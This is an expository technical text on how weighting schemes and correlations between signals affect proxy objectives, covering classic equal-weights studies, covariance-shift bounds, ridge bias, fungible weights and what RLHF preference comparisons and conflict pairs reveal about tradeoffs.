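With more than two signals, a gain on one can be offset by small losses on several others, so the correlations are weaker. If every pair of signals has the same correlation r, the sum of k standardised signals has variance k + k(k − 1)r. Variance can't be negative, so r can't fall below −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two signals and about −0.14 for eight. In McClelland's simulations with three or more signals, the average correlation on the frontier was close to this limit whatever the shape of the curve.

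Even a correlation as weak as −0.11 matters among eight signals, because its effect adds up over 28 pairs. Suppose one score gives a weight of 2 to four of the signals and 1 to the rest, and another swaps those weights. The two scores correlate at 0.95 if every pair of signals correlates at 0.3, but at only 0.30 if every pair correlates at −0.11. The negative covariances cancel most of the variance the scores share, so adding signals no longer makes different weightings agree.

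Einhorn and Hogarth's lower bound on the agreement with equal weights also falls. For eight signals with pairwise correlations of −0.11, McClelland calculated a minimum squared correlation of 0.03. Agreement is much higher when the true weights are less extreme. If half of them are twice as large as the rest, the correctly weighted score still has a correlation of 0.81 with an equally weighted one.

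The potential loss of value also grows with the number of signals. Suppose three quarters of the true weight is on one signal and the others share the rest equally. On the circular frontier and its higher-dimensional equivalents, McClelland's third theorem implies that equal weights keep 89% of the attainable value with two signals, 65% with four and 47% with eight.

Not every pair of signals has to conflict. A Massachusetts school board had to choose among six ways of dividing a fixed budget between language arts, mathematics, science and social studies. McClelland reports that correlations between the four areas ranged from −0.96 to 0.73 and averaged −0.33, the lowest average possible for four signals.

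### Choosing a car

In *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, Newman (1976) tested whether the weights mattered in a points system that the Automobile Club of Southern California used to judge cars. The club rated 11 characteristics on scales from 0 to 1 and gave them weights from 3 for a small turning circle to 20 for fuel economy, for a maximum score of 88. Twenty-four cars met the minimum standards.

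Higher ratings were better on every scale, but cars with good fuel economy tended to have worse acceleration, noisier interiors and less crash protection. Newman compared the club's points with an equally weighted score.

| Car | Auto Club points | Equally weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo 164E | 68 | 86 |
| Mercedes 300D | 67 | 83 |
| Audi 100LS | 64 | 81 |
| BMW 530i | 59 | 87 |

Equal weights put the BMW first, although the club's weights gave it nine points fewer than the Volvo. McClelland calls this a 13% loss. The 24 cars scored between 44 and 68 points, so nine points is also nearly two fifths of the gap between the best and worst cars.

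The two rankings were otherwise fairly similar, ordering about 88% of pairs the same way (Kendall's tau was 0.77). The BMW also beat the Volvo by only one point on the equally weighted score, so slightly different ratings could have removed the loss.

Newman tried four weighting schemes, and the Volvo came first in all of them except equal weights. One scheme gave the most important characteristic a weight of 11, the next 10, and so on down to 1. Newman wrote in his summary that three schemes had led to different "best" cars, which overstates how much his results varied.

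### The Denver ammunition decision

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard ammunition with hollow-point bullets, which they expected to be better at stopping a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and other opponents said the new bullets would cause far worse injuries. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on the three resulting criteria, which were stopping effectiveness, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The two risks were almost perfectly correlated, so the three criteria provided only two distinct signals.

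The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the variables, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The city council accepted the bullet that scored highest. Dawes, whose comparisons had supported equal weights in prediction, presents the decision as another success for choosing the right variables and adding them up.

McClelland drew the opposite lesson from the same ratings. Of 80 bullets, only three could rank first, whatever positive weights were used. With both signals scaled from 0 to 1, the three bullets' scores for stopping effectiveness and low risk of injury are (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0).

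| True weight on stopping effectiveness | Best bullet |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | (0, 1) |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | (0.28, 0.86) |
| Above 0.54 | (1, 0) |

Equal weights select the middle bullet. If the true weight on stopping effectiveness were 0.7, that bullet would have a true score of 0.45 and the best one 0.70, so equal weights would achieve only 65% of the attainable value. For true weights below 0.6, they would achieve at least 85%.

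Dawes counts eight bullets on the frontier, which is consistent with only three being able to win. A bullet at (0.5, 0.4), for example, would be on the frontier because none of the three winners dominates it. It still couldn't win, because for any weights, one of the three has a higher weighted score.

The case is weak evidence that weights don't matter. Hammond and Adelman reported that the chosen bullet had more stopping effectiveness than the old one and was less likely to cause injury, so it would have scored higher under any positive weights. Equal weights mattered only for the choice among the three potential winners, where they had some merit as a compromise. Someone who cared only about stopping effectiveness would score the three bullets at 0, 0.28 and 1, and someone who cared only about injuries would score them at 1, 0.86 and 0. The middle bullet is the only one that neither would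 score at zero.

### Correlation as a measure of a ranking

Dawes defended correlation in 1979 against a different criticism. Remus and Jenicke had objected that it ignores how serious particular mistakes are, such as rejecting a qualified student. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A graduate school with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants available, so it needs a good ranking, and he thought correlation was the right measure because it "reflects ranks so well".

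The defence of equal or arbitrary weights works best when someone is choosing many options from a large group. Stillwell and Edwards point out that if a department admits seven of eight applicants, swapping the top two doesn't change who gets in, but swapping the seventh and eighth does. If it admits only one, only the swap at the top matters. A correlation over the whole group can't show where in the ranking the swaps occur.

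They illustrate this with eight invented cars rated on four signals, whose true weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The correlation between the second and third signals was 0.06 across all eight cars, but −0.89 among the four that remained after they removed the dominated cars.

| Car | Ratings | True score | Equally weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37, 77, 99, 96 | 65.1 | 77.3 |
| 3 | 89, 85, 28, 63 | 78.7 | 66.3 |
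| 7 | 2, 81, 29, 0 | 36.1 | 28.0 |
| 8 | 5, 91, 0, 0 | 38.4 | 24.0 |

The two scores correlate at 0.90, mainly because both put cars 2 and 3 far above the others. But equal weights select car 2 and lose 17.3% of the attainable value.

Correlation is a better guide when there are many options and the calculation includes the right ones. On the circular frontier, equal weights correlated with the true score at a little under 0.4 and achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over a random pick. Much of the dispute is therefore about which options to include. Dawes himself noted that negative correlations between predictors are a problem in studies of admitted students, because a student admitted despite a low value on one predictor usually has a high value on another.

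### Weights in the right order

In McClelland's analysis, approximate weights can work well if they put the signals in the right order. On the circular frontier, if the true weight on a signal is 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 correctly treats that signal as the less important of the two and keeps at least 95% of the attainable value. He suggested rank weights as a practical method. With two signals, the more important gets 2/3 and the other gets 1/3. In the ammunition case, rank weights in the correct order would keep at least 88% of the value whatever the true weights were. Getting the order wrong loses much more value. Estimating a true weight of 0.4 as 0.6 would keep only 64%.

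Other studies mostly support this. Stillwell and Edwards compared equal weights with three kinds of rank weights on real or realistic problems: school desegregation plans in Los Angeles, hypothetical sites for nuclear waste, and 31 nondominated cars rated on the Automobile Club's characteristics. For the cars, scores from equal weights correlated at 0.73 with scores from the original weights, while scores from the rank weights correlated at 0.80 to 0.93. In the desegregation problem, every method, including equal weights, ranked the same plan first.

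Their conclusion that rank weights were superior throughout is a little too strong. For the six waste sites, one version, with weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, produced a ranking whose Kendall's tau with the original was only 0.33, compared with 0.73 for equal weights. A formula can put the signals in the right order of importance and still exaggerate how much their importance differs. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, later evaluated three formulas for turning ranks into weights and found all three "surprisingly efficacious" at identifying the best option.

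Fasolo and colleagues found that when the most important of six signals had about 41% of the total weight, consumers who used only that signal stayed within the 10% limit, even when the signals were negatively correlated.

The proxy X + 2Y doesn't benefit from any of this, because it gives Y more weight than X, while the true objective, 2X + Y, gives X more. On the circular frontier, the highest possible value of 2X + Y is 2.24. Choosing by the proxy gives 1.79, which is worse than the average of 1.91 from picking at random among evenly spaced points on the arc.

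## How a changed covariance exposes a difference in weights

The effect of correlation on 2X + Y and X + 2Y is one case of a rule that covers any two weighted scores and any number of signals. Call the true weights w, the proxy weights v and the difference between them d = w − v. For a single response, the gap between the scores is

true score − proxy score = d₁X₁ + d₂X₂ + … + dₖXₖ

The gap is itself a weighted score, with d as its weights. To get its variance, take every pair of signals, including each signal paired with itself, multiply their covariance by their two weights in d, and add up the results. In matrix notation,

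variance of the gap = dᵀΣd

Here d depends only on the two objectives and Σ depends only on the responses, so the same d can produce a tiny gap in training and a large one after Σ changes.

In the running example, d is (1, −1) and the gap is X − Y. If both signals have variance 1 and their correlation is r, the gap's variance is 2(1 − r) and the true score's variance is 5 + 4r.

| Correlation between signals, r | Variance of the gap | Variance of the true score | Gap as a share of the true score |
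|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 2.3% |
| 0.63 | 0.74 | 7.52 | 9.8% |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| −0.5 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| −0.9 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 271% |

As r falls from 0.9 to −0.9, the gap's variance grows 19-fold and the true score's variance shrinks to about a sixth. The gap's variance can exceed 100% of the true score's variance because the proxy also varies, and at r = −0.9 it tends to fall when the true score rises.

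The same rule appears in regression theory. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the extra prediction error of a set of weights in a new population by dᵀΣd, up to a constant factor, using the new population's Σ. The paper assumes that the best weights are the same in both populations and only the signals' distribution changes. The same assumption applies here, since the developers want 2X + Y throughout.

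Rescaling a proxy changes the gap but not the ranking. The comparison in the table is still fair because 2X + Y and X + 2Y always have equal variances when the signals are standardised.

### Directions with little variation

Any d for two signals is a mixture of a shift in both weights together, a(1, 1), and a shift from one weight to the other, b(1, −1). The gap's variance splits in the same way:

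dᵀΣd = 2(1 + r)a² + 2(1 − r)b²

When r is 0.9, this is 3.8a² + 0.2b², so an error of the first kind adds 19 times as much variance in training as an equal error of the second kind. The proxy 3X + 2Y differs from the true objective by 1 on both weights, which gives a gap variance of 3.8 in training. A developer comparing scores would notice that immediately. The proxy X + 2Y has weights just as far from the true ones, but its gap variance is only 0.2. When r is −0.9, the gap variance is 0.2 for 3X + 2Y and 3.8 for X + 2Y.

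The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the variances along them, 1 + r and 1 − r, are its eigenvalues. With more signals, the poorly measured directions can outnumber the others. If eight signals all correlate with each other at 0.9, the direction that raises all eight weights together has an eigenvalue of 7.3, and the other seven eigenvalues are 0.1 each. The data therefore constrain the total weight much more tightly than how it is divided among the signals.

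A change in covariance does more harm because the weight errors that remain after training aren't random. Fitting or checking the proxy on the training data removes errors along high-variance directions but leaves those along low-variance ones, which produce a larger gap when the correlations reverse. If errors were equally likely to point in any direction, the average gap for standardised signals would be the same whatever the correlations, because the eigenvalues always add up to the number of signals.

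### The worst case

Suppose developers know that the gap's variance in training is at most 0.2, but they don't know d. The largest gap they could face later depends on the ratio

dᵀΣ_new d / dᵀΣ_old d

The maximum of this ratio over all d is the largest generalised eigenvalue of the new covariance matrix relative to the old one, which is the largest λ for which Σ_new d = λΣ_old d has a nonzero solution d. If r goes from 0.9 to −0.9, the ratio is 1.9/0.1 = 19 along (1, −1) and 0.1/1.9, about 0.05, along (1, 1). The maximum is therefore 19, so an earlier variance of 0.2 can grow to at most 19 × 0.2 = 3.8. The proxy X + 2Y reaches this limit.

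A large ratio can still leave a small gap. If r falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the gap between 2X + Y and X + 2Y grows by a factor of 10, from 0.02 to 0.2, but it is still only 2.3% of the true score's variance. A smaller ratio can matter more when the gap is already larger. If r falls from 0.63, the correlation in UltraFeedback, to −0.5, the ratio is about 4, and the gap rises from 9.8% to 100% of the true score's variance.

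If the training signals are perfectly correlated, the weights can differ by any amount and still give the same score. X and Y are then the same number on every example, so 2X + Y, X + 2Y and 10X − 7Y all equal 3X, and no amount of training data can distinguish them. At r = 0.9 the data can still distinguish them, which leaves open why a fitted score would end up with the wrong weights.

### A penalty that shifts the tradeoff

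One cause is regularisation, which means adding a penalty during training to discourage large weights. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights. With unlimited data and a penalty of λ per example, it learns

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Σw

where I is the identity matrix. In effect, ridge multiplies the part of w that lies along each eigenvector by s / (s + λ), where s is the variance in that direction. High-variance parts survive nearly intact, and low-variance parts shrink a lot.

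The true weights (2, 1) are 1.5 × (1, 1) plus 0.5 × (1, −1). With r = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the first part keeps 1.9/2.0, or 95%, of its size, and the second keeps 0.1/0.2, or 50%. The learned weights are

1.425 × (1, 1) + 0.25 × (1, −1) = (1.675, 1.175)

Under the true objective, one point of truthfulness is worth two points of instruction-following, but under the learned score it is worth only 1.43. This difference arises without noise or a shortage of data, and it is hard to detect in the training set, where the learned and true scores correlate at 0.999. The correlation falls to 0.95 at r = −0.9. This penalty does much less damage than swapping the weights, but the variance of the gap between the scores still rises from 0.4% to 17% of the true score's variance.

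A heavier penalty shifts the tradeoff further. With λ = 1 the weights are about 1.03 and 0.94. As λ grows, their ratio approaches 2.9 to 2.8, the ratio of the signals' correlations with the true score. Heavy ridge regression therefore gives nearly the correlation weights that Dana and Dawes recommended for small samples. If the signals are uncorrelated in training, ridge shrinks both weights by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If the signals correlate at −0.9, a penalty of 0.1 raises the ratio to about 4.5 to 1.

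Stopping training early has a similar effect. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, corrects high-variance directions first. With r = 0.9 and a step size of 0.5, ten steps recover almost all of the (1, 1) part but only 40% of the (1, −1) part, giving weights of about 1.70 and 1.30.

The bias lasts only if the penalty per example stays fixed as the data grow. Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, show that ridge gives the lowest average error when the true weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero and λ equals the noise variance divided by the product of the number of examples and that distribution's variance. This λ tends to zero as the number of examples grows. They also show that ridge can have a much higher worst-case error than the linear method that minimises that error. Ridge mainly shrinks the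 weights along directions that varied little in training, such as the (1, −1) part in the running example. The worst-case method mainly shrinks the weights along directions that will vary little later, so it would shrink mainly the (1, 1) part.

These figures are for regression on numerical scores. A penalty on a reward model trained on comparisons also favours high-variance directions, but the exact weights would differ because the loss is logistic.

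### Too few examples

Without a penalty, the fitted weights still contain sampling error, and it is largest where the data vary least. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* gives a formula for its cost after a shift. For ordinary regression with m examples, k signals and a noise variance of σ², *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) finds an expected extra error of

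σ² / (m − k − 1) × trace(Σ_new Σ_old⁻¹)

The trace adds up the variance ratios over all directions instead of taking the largest. For two signals, it is 2 if the covariance stays the same and 19 + 1/19, or about 19.05, if r goes from 0.9 to −0.9. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, the expected error rises from 0.02 to 0.20.

A cleverer method wouldn't help much without outside information about the weights. Lei and colleagues prove that when the two covariance matrices share eigenvectors, as they do here, no method's worst-case error can be more than a fifth lower than the best linear method's. If the true weights could be arbitrarily large, that linear method's error is almost the same sum of variance ratios.

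With enough examples, ordinary regression finds the right weights if the true objective is a weighted sum of the measured signals and the training data vary at least somewhat in every direction. High correlation in training only increases the number of examples needed. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) points out that regression then predicts well in any new population, but warns that this result fails if the linear model is wrong. For human preferences, the linear model is surely wrong to some degree.

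Suppose people value 2X + Y + Z, but nobody measures Z, which correlates at 0.5 with both X and Y. When the correlation r between X and Y is 0.9, the best-fitting weights on X and Y are about 2.26 and 1.26, because each signal partly predicts Z. The correct weights, 2 and 1, fit the training data worse, and collecting more data won't change that.

### Fungible weights

The best-fitting weights may not be the right ones, so other weights that fit almost as well also matter. Waller (2008) showed in *Fungible weights in multiple regression* that with three or more signals, any set of weights other than the best belongs to an infinite family that explains exactly the same share of the outcome's variance. Waller called these weights fungible, meaning interchangeable.

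Waller's *Generate Fungible Regression Weights*, the documentation for a statistics program, gives an example with three signals that correlate with each other at 0.56, 0.73 and 0.77, and with the outcome at 0.34 to 0.39. The example allows the explained variance to drop by one percentage point. The two alternative sets of weights below make the third signal count as much and as little as possible within that limit.

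| Weights | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 17.6% |
| Alternative A | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 16.6% |
| Alternative B | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.09 | 16.6% |

Signal 3 is the most important signal in A, and B penalizes it. Both still correlate at 0.97 with the best-fitting score, and they correlate at 0.89 with each other. If the three signals became uncorrelated, the correlation between A and B would fall from 0.89 to 0.20.

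The reason is again dᵀΣd, which here is the fit lost when the weights differ from the best ones by d. Weights that lose the same amount of fit form an ellipsoid around the best weights, longest in the directions where the data vary least. For 2X + Y at r = 0.9, the weights that lose 0.2 in fit form an ellipse more than four times as long as it is wide, and the proxy X + 2Y is at one end of it.

Waller and Jones (2009), in *Locating the extrema of fungible regression weights*, developed methods for finding the sets of weights in a family that are most and least similar to the best weights. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two sets of weights. If the signals are standardised and uncorrelated, this cosine equals the correlation between the two scores, so it gives a rough forecast of how far the scores could diverge.

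With two signals, a simple formula shows what makes the weights sensitive. For any chosen correlation ρ between the best-fitting score and an alternative, there are only two alternatives, and their weights on X differ by

2ρ√(1 − ρ²) × |correlation of Y with the outcome| / √(1 − r²)

The weight on X can vary widely if Y predicts the outcome well, because Y can then make up for the change. Correlation between X and Y widens the range further. Suppose both signals correlate at 0.5 with the outcome, so the best weights are equal, and the alternative weights give predictions that correlate at 0.99 with the best ones. One signal's weight is then about 1.3 times the other's if X and Y are uncorrelated, and 4.3 times if they correlate at 0.9. Either signal can have the larger weight.

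The range of fungible weights doesn't depend on sample size, so more data won't narrow it as it would a confidence interval. Unlike in the perfectly correlated case, where several sets of weights fit equally well, there is a single best set, and enough data will find it. But its small advantage in fit may not be a good reason to trust its tradeoffs.

Equal weights avoid the issue because they don't have to be estimated. *Interrogating the validity of cumulative indices of environmental and genetic risk*, which discusses scores that count children's risk factors, notes that the problem largely vanishes if equal weighting is justified. That is a strong condition, since equal weights are themselves a choice of tradeoff, and the training data may not be able to show that the choice is wrong.

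### What comparisons pin down

Reward models learn from choices between responses instead of numerical scores, but the same geometry applies. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in a statistical survey of RLHF that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, Bradley-Terry training is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The weights therefore affect the fit only through the difference in reward they produce between the two responses.

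Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, put a limit on the error. They assume that the true reward is linear in k known features and that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. If d is the difference between the true weights and the ones fitted to n comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

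dᵀΣ_D d ≤ C × (k + log(1/δ)) / n

under certain regularity conditions, where C is a constant. Σ_D is built like a covariance matrix from the feature differences in the labelled pairs. If each pair consists of two independently chosen responses, Σ_D is on average twice the ordinary covariance matrix, so it has the same weak directions.

The bound therefore limits the error only as measured on the training comparisons. If those comparisons use responses with r = 0.9 and later responses have r = −0.9, the guaranteed limit on the gap is 19 times as high. Restoring the original limit would take 19 times as many comparisons of the same kind.

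### Coverage

A short argument connects this error to the choice of a response. Suppose b is the truly best response but the proxy picks c. Since c has the higher proxy score, or at least ties, the loss in true score can't exceed the gap for b minus the gap for c. This is d multiplied by the difference in features, z = b − c. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

loss ≤ √(dᵀΣd) × √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z)

The first factor is the error as measured in training, which shrinks with more data. The second is larger when the training data cover the difference between the two responses poorly. At r = 0.9, it is 1.03 if b is one point better on both signals, and 4.47 if b is one point better on X and one point worse on Y. Two different options on a Pareto frontier always differ in opposite directions on X and Y, as in the latter case.

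Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents on a fixed dataset, use the same idea to state how much coverage they need. *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (2023) defines a "relative condition number" as the largest ratio in any direction between the feature matrix of the agent's later behaviour and that of the dataset. This is again the largest generalised eigenvalue. Requiring it to be small is much weaker than requiring every later response to be reasonably common in the data, because a linear reward can score a new combination of features provided that the data varied in the relevant directions.

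Weaker coverage gives a weaker guarantee when some of the data are corrupted. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who can alter a fraction ε of the comparisons. If the data cover every direction well, the bound on the agent's loss grows almost in proportion to ε. If only the relative condition number is limited, the bound grows with the fourth root of ε when ε is small. For 1% corruption, ignoring constants, that is 0.32 instead of about 0.01. The true losses may be smaller than these upper bounds.

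### Pessimism about unfamiliar tradeoffs

Zhu and colleagues also show that a reward can fit the comparisons well and still lead to poor choices. They construct a problem with four possible actions in which choosing by the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number n of comparisons above one. A pessimistic method instead considers all the weights consistent with the data and scores each option by the lowest reward it gets under any of them. The loss from this method shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

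In the running example, suppose the fitted reward is X + 2Y, where X and Y are measured in standard deviations from their means. Suppose also that weights are plausible if their gap from the fitted reward has a variance of at most 0.2 at r = 0.9. The weights in 2X + Y are plausible because their gap variance is exactly 0.2.

| Response (X, Y) | True score | Fitted score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
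| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 2.54 |
| (−1, 2.5) | 0.5 | 4 | 0.48 |
| (2.5, −1) | 4 | 0.5 | −3.02 |

The fitted reward is highest for the second response, the worst of the three. The pessimistic score is highest for the first, which is much better but not the best. Pessimism protects against a wrong tradeoff by avoiding lopsided responses, including those the developers would want, but it doesn't reveal the right tradeoff.

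This fits the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues, which requires the data to cover the average features of the comparison policy, but not every direction in feature space. If the best policy improves both signals together, strongly correlated data are enough. The guarantee is weak if the best policy gives up a lot of one signal for the other.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a plausible set of the same shape to link a practical training penalty to pessimism. It measures the set with the covariance of responses from the fine-tuned starting model, assuming that the preference data come from much the same distribution. This assumption is less likely to hold for a dataset like UltraFeedback, whose responses come from 17 models.

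Explicit pessimism may be unnecessary when training includes a KL penalty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that simply optimising the fitted reward is then efficient, as long as the data cover a single suitable policy. The penalty keeps every candidate for the best policy within a bounded ratio of the starting model's probabilities. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy can make a response at most e^(1/β) times as likely as before, and the variance in any direction can grow by at most the same factor. That factor is 7.4 when β is 0.5 but about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so with a weak penalty this limit offers almost no protection against a change in covariance.

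### Choosing which pairs to label

The theory can also help choose which pairs to ask about before any labels exist. Zhu and colleagues suggest pairs whose feature differences the existing data cover poorly. At r = 0.9, by their measure, a pair that differs by (1, −1) is about 4.4 times as far from what the data cover as a pair that differs by (1, 1).

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, extend this to the final language model. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With enough comparisons, the policy's expected shortfall from the best one, including the KL penalty, is governed by

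trace(I_π Σ_D⁻¹) / n

They prove upper and lower bounds of this form, which match up to constants. The Fisher information matrix I_π measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. For a policy that is linear in its features, I_π is the covariance of the features among the best policy's own responses. The expression then compares the later covariance with the training covariance, as the one for ordinary regression does. If the features had a correlation of r = −0.9 in the best policy's responses, labelling pairs whose feature differences were uncorrelated, instead of correlated at 0.9, would cut the trace from about 19 to 2 for the same overall spread.

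Han and colleagues propose generating many responses and labelling only the pairs that make this trace small. In their simulations, choosing pairs by how likely the starting model was to produce them worked poorly. Their method also beat simpler selection rules when they trained small language models. The proofs assume that some policy in the chosen family is exactly right, which is only approximately true of real models.

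The candidate responses also need to differ in every direction that matters. If a model's more truthful responses always follow instructions better, and by the same margin, then every possible pair differs along the direction (1, 1). Labellers could compare every pair without revealing how much instruction-following they would give up for truthfulness.

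## What preference comparisons reveal about tradeoffs

Suppose one response beats another by a points on truthfulness (X) and b points on instruction-following (Y), where either number can be negative. Ignoring noise, a labeller whose objective is w₁X + w₂Y chooses the first response when

w₁a + w₂b > 0

If a and b are both positive, this holds for all positive weights, so the choice doesn't rule any of them out. The same goes for a pair that ties on one signal. If a is positive and b is negative, choosing the first response implies that

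w₁/w₂ > |b|/a

Two responses form a conflict pair when each is better on at least one signal. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) turns each preference stated in a comparison into a linear inequality on the unknown weights.

A few well-chosen conflict pairs can locate the tradeoff fairly closely. A labeller who follows 2X + Y prefers a response rated (5, 2) to one rated (3, 5), by 12 to 11, which implies that the ratio of X's weight to Y's is above 1.5. The same labeller prefers (3, 5) to (4, 2), by 11 to 10, which implies a ratio below 3. These choices rule out both the proxy X + 2Y and equal weights. The five training responses in the opening example narrow the ratio much less. Nine of their ten pairs fit every positive ratio, and the choice of E over D shows only that the ratio is above 1, so 100X + Y would fit as well as 2X + Y.

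How often labellers make mistakes can also provide information about the weights. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and two responses differ only by one point of truthfulness, they choose the more truthful one 88% of the time under 2X + Y and 73% of the time under X + 2Y. But under 2X + Y, a conflict pair that differs by (1, −1) provides about 7.5 times as much statistical information about how to divide the weight as a pair that differs by (1, 0), and a pair that differs by (1, 1) provides none. The information from mistakes also depends on the Bradley-Terry formula being right. If labellers make mistakes equally often on easy and hard pairs, their mistakes provide no information about the weights.

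### How often signals conflict

For normally distributed differences, the share of conflict pairs depends only on the correlation r between a and b. Standardise both and write

b = ra + √(1 − r²)c

where c is a standard normal variable independent of a. Now plot each pair as a point (a, c). The points spread evenly in all directions around the origin. The line a = 0 divides them by which response is more truthful, and the line b = 0 divides them by which one follows instructions better. The two signals disagree in a pair of opposite wedges between these lines, each with an angle of arccos(r). Dividing the combined angle by a full turn gives

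share of conflict pairs = arccos(r)/π = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the same formula. When labellers compare two independently drawn responses, the differences in the signals are as correlated as the signals themselves.

The argument also works for two weighted scores if r is replaced with the correlation between the scores. The earlier tables' figures for the share of pairs that 2X + Y and X + 2Y order differently come from this calculation.

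| Correlation between signals, r | Conflict pairs | Pairs the scores order differently | As a share of conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% | 5% | 34% |
| 0.63 | 28% | 10% | 35% |
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 41% |
| −0.5 | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| −0.9 | 86% | 62% | 72% |

The two scores rank a conflict pair differently only when the points lost on Y are between half and twice the points gained on X. Outside that range, one response leads by enough on its better signal that both scores rank it higher. At r = −0.9, most pairs lose about one point on Y for each point gained on X, which is within the range, so the two scores rank them differently.

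### Conflicts in real preference data

*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) counts conflicts between helpfulness and other qualities in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings from 0 to 4, excluding pairs that tied on either quality. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports the correlations between the same ratings, so we can compare the counts with the formula.

| Quality compared with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict pairs, by formula | Conflict pairs, counted |
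|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 18% | 3% |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 28% | 7% |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 42% | 20% |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 42% | 23% |

The formula overstates the conflicts every time. One likely reason is that coarse ratings turn many close pairs into ties, and conflicts are most common among close pairs. The correlations also pool responses to different prompts, whereas labellers compare responses to the same prompt. Whatever the reason, these ratings contain less information about tradeoffs than their correlations suggest.

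In UltraFeedback, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness conflicted with instruction-following in 16% of pairs, with honesty in 18% and with truthfulness in 19%. Conflicts are much more common when safety is one of the qualities. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in 54% of pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. By the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about −0.12.

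The share of pairs with a conflict also depends on how many qualities researchers consider. Li and colleagues found some conflict in 12% of HelpSteer pairs when they considered three qualities and in 18% when they considered all five.

Outside text, correlations between reward dimensions can be close to zero. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) measured five reward dimensions in a dataset of image preferences. Aesthetic scores correlated at −0.05 and −0.07 with two automated scores and at 0.01 with the human preference labels.

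High correlations between ratings may also come partly from a halo effect, in which a rater's good overall impression raises the ratings for every separate quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tests for this in essay scoring and attributes most of the raw correlation between traits to real differences in ability. After statistical adjustment, the median remaining correlation for language-model judges was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, while human raters had values from 0.36 to 0.59. If GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback have a similar halo, the qualities of the responses conflict more often than the ratings show.

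### Should developers discard conflict pairs?

Some researchers treat conflict pairs as a defect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, report explicit conflicts in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples and attribute them mainly to poor data quality. Their method keeps the pairs where preferences on separate qualities agree most. Training on a 30% subset selected this way gave better results than training on all the data, measured mostly by how often a judge preferred the model's responses. This measures overall quality and can't show whether the model makes the tradeoffs its developers want.

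Li and colleagues tested the effect of conflicts by training on equal-sized subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were conflict pairs. Average performance on both objectives fell as the share of conflict pairs rose. They attribute this to the two objectives' losses being exact opposites on a conflict pair, so that they pull training in opposite directions.

The losses do pull in opposite directions, but they aren't exact opposites, and the difference matters here. Suppose the objective that favours the first response has weight w and the other has weight 1 − w. In direct preference optimisation, each policy implies a reward for each response. If the first response's implied reward is higher by m, the combined loss is

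−w log σ(m) − (1 − w) log σ(−m)

where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m). This is smallest when σ(m) = w. With a weight of three quarters on the first objective, training therefore moves the policy towards a 75% preference for the first response. With equal weights, it moves the policy towards indifference. So a conflict pair does teach the policy a tradeoff, though a crude one that ignores how much better each response is. What it can't do is push the policy to improve on both objectives at once, as an agreeing pair does.

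This fits another of Li and colleagues' results. When they trained on fewer conflict pairs, changing the weights generally had less effect on how the models performed on the two objectives.

In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that chooses which pairs to label and for which objective. They compared it with a version that skipped conflict pairs and used the same number of labels on other pairs. Skipping conflict pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, although the effect was small on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

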